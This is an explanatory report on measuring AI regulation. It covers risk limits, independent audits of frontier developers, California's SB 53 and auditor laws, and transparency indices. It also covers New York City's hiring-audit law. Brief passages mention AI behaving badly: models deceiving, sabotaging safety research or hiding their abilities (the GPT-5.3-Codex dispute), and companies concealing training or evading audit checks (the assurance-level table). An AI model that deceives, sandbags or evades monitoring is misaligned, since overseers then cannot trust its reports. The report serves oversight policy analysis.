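| NIST AI 800-2 and 800-3 | A model's test performance and its uncertainty | A more trustworthy result, with no certificate or pass mark |

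SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to cover ten topics, one of which is how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The law doesn't name any, so a developer could point to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which wouldn't show whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

A *numerical risk limit* sets how likely a harm of a given size may be. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A plant with a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people has an expected 0.1 deaths a year, the same as a plant with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000.

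Many regulators set disproportionately stricter limits on larger accidents. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants tolerates accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but those with at least 100 deaths only once in 10 million years, so the permitted probability falls a hundredfold for a tenfold increase in deaths.

The best-known limit is in aviation, where any system failure that would cause a catastrophe must have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this limit on past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from system failures, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate by 100 to get the limit for each.

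Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability of failure from the records of its parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent pumps both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. The calculation greatly understates the risk if one cause, such as contaminated fluid, can disable both pumps.

A limit on risk also needs a defined scope. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. At that rate, 400 reactors around the world would be expected to have one case every 25 years. Regulators setting a limit for AI would similarly need to specify whether it covers a conversation, a model, a company or the whole industry.

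In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider how such limits could work for the most capable models. For example, a model might be prohibited from raising the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider risk limits more principled than *capability thresholds*, which restrict a model once it can do something dangerous, because risk limits address the harm directly. They also think regulators should ultimately set the limits. The physicist Max Tegmark has gone further and urged companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI before they build it.

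The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well enough. Suppose that 10 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that a model adds 0.2 percentage points to each group's chance of success. The expected increase is 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. But if both inputs could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from one extra attack in 5,000 years to two a year. If the limit were one extra attack in 1,000 years, a developer and its critics could use the same evidence and disagree about whether the model met it. Aircraft engineers can narrow this kind of range by checking how often pumps fail, but there is no such record for attacks with AI, and attackers change their methods.

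Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. For now, they advise companies to define risk limits, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds, which are easier to test.

Nuclear power offers some support for estimating risk even when the estimates are rough. In 1975, a US government study produced the first detailed probabilities for reactor accidents. Critics showed that it understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after operators misread a small coolant leak. The study's overall risk estimates were unreliable, but it had correctly identified small leaks and human error as major sources of danger. An AI developer that has to write down its risk estimate might likewise learn which assumption matters most,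 even if the final number shouldn't be trusted.

A numerical risk estimate can also be falsely reassuring, especially when it comes from the company that wants to release the model. As a check, regulators could ask developers to forecast less severe events as well, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks that cause $10 million in damage. If these events happen often enough, regulators could learn within a few years which developers forecast them accurately. They could then give more weight to those developers' estimates of rarer disasters, though skill at forecasting smaller events may not carry over to rarer ones.

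The objection is much weaker for harms that are common enough to count. A regulator could already set a maximum rate of serious errors for benefits software, or a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres for self-driving cars. A limit would matter most for catastrophic risks from frontier models, but the evidence for setting one is poorest there.

### Who sets the limit today

Developers of frontier models set their own limits on acceptable risk. The EU's Code of Practice normally requires them to define *risk tiers* by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For example, one company might set its top tier for cyberattacks at breaking into a simulated corporate network in 50% of attempts, and another might set it at 90%. Both tiers would be measurable, but a model that succeeded 70% of the time would reach only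 the first company's top tier.

The European Parliament reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the code of practice, which doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

SB 53 is even less specific. It doesn't require a developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities to be measurable, and developers can read its phrase "foreseeable and material" in very different ways. One might consider a 1% chance of disaster immaterial, while another might act on a 0.01% chance.

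The table lists the main phrases in these laws that someone would have to turn into measurements before they could tell whether a system or model complies.

| Requirement | Measure it assumes | What is unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9: remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | The probability and severity of each harm | The highest acceptable risk |
| AI Act, Article 9: testing against "probabilistic thresholds" | An error rate from tests | The pass mark and the number of tests |
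| AI Act, Article 10: "sufficiently representative" data | A comparison between the data and the people the system will affect | Which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow |
| AI Act, Article 15: "appropriate level of accuracy" | A score for performance in the intended use | The metric and the minimum score |
| AI Act, Article 5: "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against sexual images | How often testers can produce a banned image | The tolerable rate and how hard testers must try |
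| EU Code of Practice: acceptable systemic risk | Tiers based on a model's capabilities | Where the tiers begin and which tests to use |
| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: "foreseeable and material" risk of catastrophe | The probability of an incident above the legal threshold for harm | The probability that counts as material and the period it covers |
| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Results from capability tests | The tests, the scores and what must happen when a model reaches them |

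## Independent audits and how to judge them

Developers of frontier models set their own limits on risk and usually also report whether they have stayed within them. An *audit* is an examination of a developer's claims and practices by an independent party. It can show whether the developer's published account is true and reveal undisclosed practices. But some audits are much deeper than others, and auditors make mistakes, so the number of completed audits is a poor measure of whether a law is working.

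### An audit from start to finish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Fortune (2026) reports that its lead writer, a former OpenAI policy chief, has founded a nonprofit institute that calls for such audits. Several co-authors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became compulsory.

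Suppose a developer says that its new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and that it followed its safety framework before releasing the model. An auditor and the company first agree on the scope of the audit. The company's statement covers one model, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An accurate audit of only the public product could still miss the greatest danger. The company may have an unreleased model that its staff use with fewer safeguards, or a special version for one customer. It may also guard its public website well and its model weights badly, in which case a thief could copy the weights and run the model with no safeguards.

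The auditor then needs access. With *black-box* access, it can only send the model requests and read the answers. *Grey-box* access includes some of the model's internal workings, and *white-box* access includes all of them. An auditor may also switch off the safety filters to see what an attacker who defeated them could do, read internal risk assessments and interview staff. Someone who has only a published summary can do none of this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate".

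Before testing, the auditor writes down what would count as good enough. This is the weakest step at present, because no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough to use. An auditor who checked only whether a company followed its own framework could confirm that the company had kept a very weak promise. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to also compare companies against regulations and industry best practice.

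Next, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and adds its own, using questions the company hasn't seen. Suppose the company reported that its model completed 2 of 40 hacking exercises. The auditor might get the same result, then give the model better tools and more attempts and see it complete 9. The first result would show that the company reported its test honestly, and the second that the test understated what the model could do. The auditor should also check that the model it tested is the one customers use.

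The findings should include what the auditor couldn't examine. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. The company can correct factual errors in the draft and fix problems before publication. British and American government testers have already found flaws that developers fixed before release. These fixes improve safety, but unless the auditor also lists the original findings, a company that fixed ten serious flaws could receive the same final report as one that never had any.

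Finally, the auditor gives the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and publishes a version without the confidential information. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government website, advises evaluators to explain why they ran a test, which risks it addressed and in which contexts the results apply. Without that explanation, readers may treat a finding about one model as a judgment of the whole company.

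### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
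| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, past incidents and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
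| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

These levels would help a reader interpret two reports that both conclude "we found no serious problem". A level 1 report might be based on a small team testing one model for three weeks, while for a level 3 report, auditors would have watched all the company's major training runs and releases.

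The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It roughly estimates that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that SB 53 counts as a large developer. Expense is therefore a poor reason to skip level 2, though an audit also takes staff time and creates a risk of leaks.

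At the end of 2025, auditing practice fell far short of these goals. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They usually examined a model once, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting them back. They focused much more on testing models than on examining how companies made decisions, and they worked under confidential contracts. Developers sometimes didn't name the evaluators they used. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the companies that let outsiders test models before release do so voluntarily.

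Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. They place the best current practice at level 1, which some other industries wouldn't consider an audit. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

### What California requires, and what it may require next

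California nearly made audits compulsory in 2024 with SB 1047, which was vetoed. The bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and show the full report to the attorney general on request, according to LegiPlex, a legislative database. Illinois has since passed an audit requirement, which applies from January 2028.

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 lets the state designate *independent verification organisations*, expert bodies that review AI systems for safety risks. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a company's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability in a later lawsuit. Companies may therefore have a reason to volunteer for an audit, but a court can still find them liable after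 a clean one.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts AI audits to join a state register and meet standards for independence and reporting.

Newsom then issued an order to speed up both laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, binds state agencies but places no duties on companies.

| Deadline | What the Government Operations Agency must do |
|---|---|
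| November 16, 2026 | Recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws |
| May 1, 2027 | Publish the criteria and application process for verification organisations |
| December 1, 2027 | Finish its first set of duties for the register of auditors and begin the next |

California has not yet decided who will qualify as a verification organisation or set a standard for what an adequate audit must include. An earlier version of SB 813, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have had a new commission write minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety. If the state designates the organisations before it settles such standards, two of them could properly audit the same developer against different criteria.

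The order asked the agency to consider stationing verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers. It also asked about independent checks of the documents they must already produce, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of the incidents developers must report.

The agency's recommendations came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. These proposals would make a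 voluntary system compulsory, but the governor's list of them includes no test or pass mark.

None of this is law yet. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four legislators have drafted bills based on the recommendations and that Newsom planned another order so agencies could prepare. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he wants independent verification in law. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes one bill that would station auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models.

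### Auditing the auditors

If audits become compulsory, someone will have to check their quality. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would inspect audits, bar bad auditors and write auditing standards, subject to government approval. Such a board could collect several measures of audit quality.

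| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found and missed | Plant known flaws in a test system and count how many the auditor finds | Real flaws may be harder to find |
| Agreement between auditors | Have two teams examine the same system separately | Both teams may make the same mistake |
| Repeat audits | Redo a random sample of each auditor's tests | The model may have changed in the meantime |
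| Findings corrected | Count the serious flaws that the company fixed and the auditor retested | Auditors may report flaws that are easy to fix |
| Later incidents | Compare incidents at audited companies with what the auditors concluded | Serious incidents are rare |

The number of flaws an audit finds is hard to interpret alone, because an auditor that finds few may be careless or may have a careful client. Having two teams audit the same client separately makes it possible to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team caught half of the first team's flaws. If it catches half of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. The two teams together have found 25, so about five remain. The number remaining is probably higher, since a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

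Auditors can also disagree because their methods differ. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that comparing evaluations requires looking at both how testers run a model and how they score its answers. If two teams disagree only because one gave the model more time, the remedy is a better standard rather than a new auditor.

Later incidents are the closest of these measures to actual harm, but they are hard to use under a voluntary scheme such as SB 813. Careful companies may be more likely to volunteer, so audited companies could have fewer incidents than others even if the audits were useless.

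### What happened when Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has tested an audit system much more rigorously than anyone has tested AI audits. Certain factories there had to have their pollution audited every year by auditors they chose and paid themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories and published the results in 2013.

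The researchers picked 233 of the factories at random for a new system, in which they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had missed nearly nine in ten of the violators. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Factories were assigned to the new system at random, so the researchers could attribute the difference to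 the reforms. But the reforms changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each change contributed.

A regulator could copy all of these reforms for AI. Checking the auditors would be harder, because a judgement that a company has a poor safety culture can't be checked against an exact measurement, as a reading of a chimney's smoke can. There are also too few frontier developers for an experiment of this size. A regulator could still choose models at random for a second audit and publish how often the second team found a serious problem that the first had missed.

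### Objections to relying on auditors

The Gujarat results support the common complaint that companies pay for their own audits. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, lists conflicts of interest among the problems California is trying to solve. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may go easy on a client to keep its business. Some other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

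An essay in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay for assessments through a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would help start. This would weaken the link between each company and its auditor. The fund wouldn't be enough if the companies could still choose their auditors, or if they ran it together and all preferred lenient ones. An independent body should both assign and pay the auditors.

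There may also be too few qualified auditors. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would let them help with specific technical questions if they disclosed their holdings, but wouldn't let them lead those companies' audits. An August 2026 essay in Fortune argues that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers and security researchers to it. That is plausible in the long run, but training experts takes time. If a law required deep audits of every developer at once, the audits would probably be shallow, so it would make sense to start with the few companies with the most capable models.

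Companies also worry that auditors could leak their secrets, while auditors worry that if they send their test questions to a company's servers, the company could train its next model to pass. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes "Double Blind Evals", a method meant to keep the model secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the company. Its thirty authors, led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, ran it in August 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper and older models. Earlier trials described by Brundage and colleagues had used only small systems that weren't in commercial use, so this is progress, but it doesn't show that the method would work for a full audit of the most capable models. For confidential documents, auditors can work at the company's offices on its own computers, as buyers' advisers sometimes do before a merger.

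The most serious danger is false reassurance. A clean report can become outdated within days if the company changes its model, which is why Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically after a major change. Even a current report can mislead. Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems have a serious hidden flaw, and auditors catch 60% of such flaws and never raise a false alarm. They will find 12 flawed systems and give the other 88 clean reports, of which 8, or about 9%, will be wrong. If auditors caught 90%, only 2 of 82 clean reports, or about 2%, would be wrong. A customer, judge or legislator can't tell which error rate applies unless somebody has measured how much the auditors miss.

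## Measuring whether disclosure rules work

Few AI laws require audits yet, but many are *disclosure rules*, which make companies publish information about their systems or safety practices. Publication reduces harm only if someone reads the documents and reacts to them. To find out whether such a rule works, an evaluator has to check whether companies published the documents, whether the documents are complete and accurate, and whether anyone acted on them.

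| Question | Possible indicator | Who measures it today |
|---|---|---|
| Did companies publish? | Share of covered companies that posted every required document on time | Researchers and watchdogs, for some companies |
| Is it complete? | Share of required items that each document covers in useful detail | Academic indices, using their own lists of items |
| Is it true? | Share of a random sample of statements that an auditor with inside access confirms | Nobody systematically, though auditors have checked some claims |
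| Did anyone act on it? | Number of decisions by customers, investors, officials or the company itself that someone can trace to a disclosure | Almost nobody |

### How researchers score companies

The best-known measure of completeness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover how people use it. One indicator is whether the developer discloses its risk thresholds.

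Seven companies wrote reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and on average they clarified, corrected or updated 19 disclosures and gained nearly 10 points. Part of a score therefore reflects how much work a company puts into the exercise.

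The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the researchers found |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports, including new disclosures |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports for seven, researchers' reports for six |

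The drop from 58 to 41 doesn't show that companies became 17 points more secretive, because both the indicators and the mix of companies changed. The researchers kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, adapted 36 others, and wrote 55 new ones. They also made several standards stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

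Individual disclosures provide better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, revealed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had one of the highest scores. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the index team contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Publishing a separate average for the nine unchanged indicators would give a fairer comparison over time, though nine is a small sample.

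A high score isn't evidence that a model is safe. Every indicator counts equally, so a company earns as much for disclosing how much water it used for training as for disclosing the results of its risk tests. A company could fail all ten indicators in the categories for model risks and mitigations and still score 90. It can also earn some points without revealing the information. If a company doesn't know how much energy its training used, it gets the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that knows.

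The index is more useful for finding gaps in disclosure. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. If the training data included the answers, a good result may show only that the model memorized them, so readers can't fully interpret the test results that companies publish.

Companies disclose less about training data than about most other subjects, perhaps partly because they fear lawsuits. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally prefer breaking a disclosure rule to revealing facts that expose them to copyright or privacy claims. California's training data law, AB 2013, makes this choice easy because the civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

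Anthropic is in the middle group on the transparency index but gets the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which judges safety practices more broadly. The Safety Index gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The two indexes' results aren't independent evidence, because the institute gives Anthropic credit for its relative transparency.

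### The promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated on AI safety, security and public trust. A study of these commitments can show how hard it is to check a vague duty from the outside, but not how companies would respond to a law, because breaking the commitments carried no penalty.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had kept that part of its promise. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, at 13.3%.

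The scores measure public evidence of conduct, not conduct itself. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which doesn't fit the scores it reports for individual companies.) Some of those 11 may have had excellent security but not disclosed it, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything.

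Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they didn't make models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

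The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who awarded points at random at the study's average rate would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague promises, such as the one to "empower" trust and safety teams. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them and require companies to publish it. They also want companies to make clear whether the promise led them to change anything.

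### SB 53's first year

Unlike the White House promises, SB 53's publication duties have had legal force since January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying changes applies only to a "material modification". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define this term.

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 before the law took effect, and OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework. But nobody can calculate a reliable compliance rate without knowing which companies and models the law covers. Its threshold is based on training compute, which Wan and colleagues found to be one of the subjects companies were most secretive about. If a developer published nothing, an outsider might not know whether it had broken the law or was below the threshold.

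Publication also reveals little about what companies do in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) covers an earlier set of voluntary promises and distinguishes publishing a framework from implementing it. For at least two companies that had published a framework, the institute couldn't tell how much of it they had implemented. For others, it relied on the companies' own survey answers.

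The best-known alleged breach of SB 53 concerns whether OpenAI followed its own framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards its framework required for that level of risk. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

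OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect measures. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

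Counting documents would have revealed no problem, because the framework and the safety report were both public. Disclosure did at least allow readers to identify the dispute, which counts in its favour. To resolve it, the state would have to decide what the framework meant on the day of the release and whether the model had long-range autonomy. It might also have to decide whether OpenAI's clarification changed the framework enough to count as a material modification.

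Under SB 53, a false statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). This exemption is fair to companies working with uncertain evidence, but an evaluator counting violations would need to know what the company knew at the time.

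The Midas Project keeps a public list of changes to safety policies and alleged breaches. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it says companies seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Its examples deserve attention, but a list of alleged failures can't show how often companies keep their promises. To measure that, a reviewer would need to list every commitment in a framework and check a random sample.

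Reviewers can check for unannounced changes by saving each version of a framework and comparing it with the next. *Silent Revision* (2026) is an early attempt to measure such changes. A useful indicator for SB 53 would be the share of material changes for which the developer published a justification within 30 days.

Outsiders have the least information about a model when a company uses it only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate the risks if nobody outside could check its account. The paper still argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That deterrent depends on the truth coming out, so it will be weakest for problems that only the company's staff can see.

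### New York City's hiring law

Researchers and officials know far more about compliance with New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an older law on a different subject, software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool has had to get an independent *bias audit* every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 men and 45 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an *impact ratio* of 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing it, although other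 laws against discrimination would still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures are not compliance rates, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Coverage therefore depends on how each employer uses the software, which outsiders can't see. The compliance rate for audits was 100% if only the 18 employers that posted audits used covered tools, but about 9% if half of the 391 employers did.

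The researchers call this situation *null compliance*, meaning an outsider can confirm that some employers complied but can't show that any of the others failed to comply. They list seven possible reasons for finding no documents, only some of which would be breaches.

| Possible reason | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use an automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
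| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but considers publication too risky | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends notices to candidates by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit summary |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

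Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Employers with bad results have the most to lose by publishing them, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8.

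The published audits also have gaps. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every one and found 116 by November 2024. These audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the record researchers would need to see whether a tool had improved.

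Many audits lacked information about some applicants' sex or ethnicity, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 500 men and 54 of 300 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. It also selects 20 of 200 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 200 were women, the true ratio would be 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that the missing data could often change whether a tool passed the 0.8 test.

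The city's own checks were not much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real, the department missed at least 16. Several could belong to one company, so the finding doesn't mean that 17 companies broke the law.

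The 32 companies had all published audits, so the review didn't cover employers that had published nothing. The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was advised to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

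The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That was a weak defence, because it received few of the complaints and didn't look for breaches in other ways. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches without them. The sources disagree about whether it had the power to do more. *Null Compliance* says the law gave it no proactive investigative powers, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement.

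Nobody can tell from this evidence whether the law has reduced discrimination. The City of New York has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central, permanent collection of audits in a standard format. The city could also require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it thinks the law doesn't cover the tool, to explain why. Failing to declare would then be a breach in itself, and inspectors could check a random sample of the declarations. California could similarly ask developers to declare their largest training run to the state, confidentially if necessary.

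### Does disclosure change what companies do?

The best-known evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspections. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, that customers had begun to favour cleaner restaurants, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20%. For years, supporters cited the study as proof that disclosure could save lives.

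In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in illness with better data and found no good evidence that the grades had caused it. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. The rise in inspection scores doesn't prove that restaurants became cleaner either, because some inspectors seem to have become more generous. After the grades began, an unusual number of restaurants scored just enough for an A.

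AI disclosures are harder to act on than restaurant grades. A diner sees the grade at the door and can eat somewhere else. A job seeker has to find the audit on an employer's website and understand impact ratios, and may need the job regardless of the result. *Null Compliance* adds that candidates get no information about bias among the people who would otherwise review their applications. For catastrophic risks, the potential victims may not be customers, so any pressure on the developer has to come from others, such as legislators, investors and business clients.

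Business clients may already have some influence on how much companies disclose. The three companies with the highest scores on the transparency index all sell mainly to other businesses. Those buyers may ask for more information than consumers do, but these companies could also be more open for other reasons.

Scoring can lead companies to publish more, at least for a while. In 2024, when the index's researchers first asked developers for reports, the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

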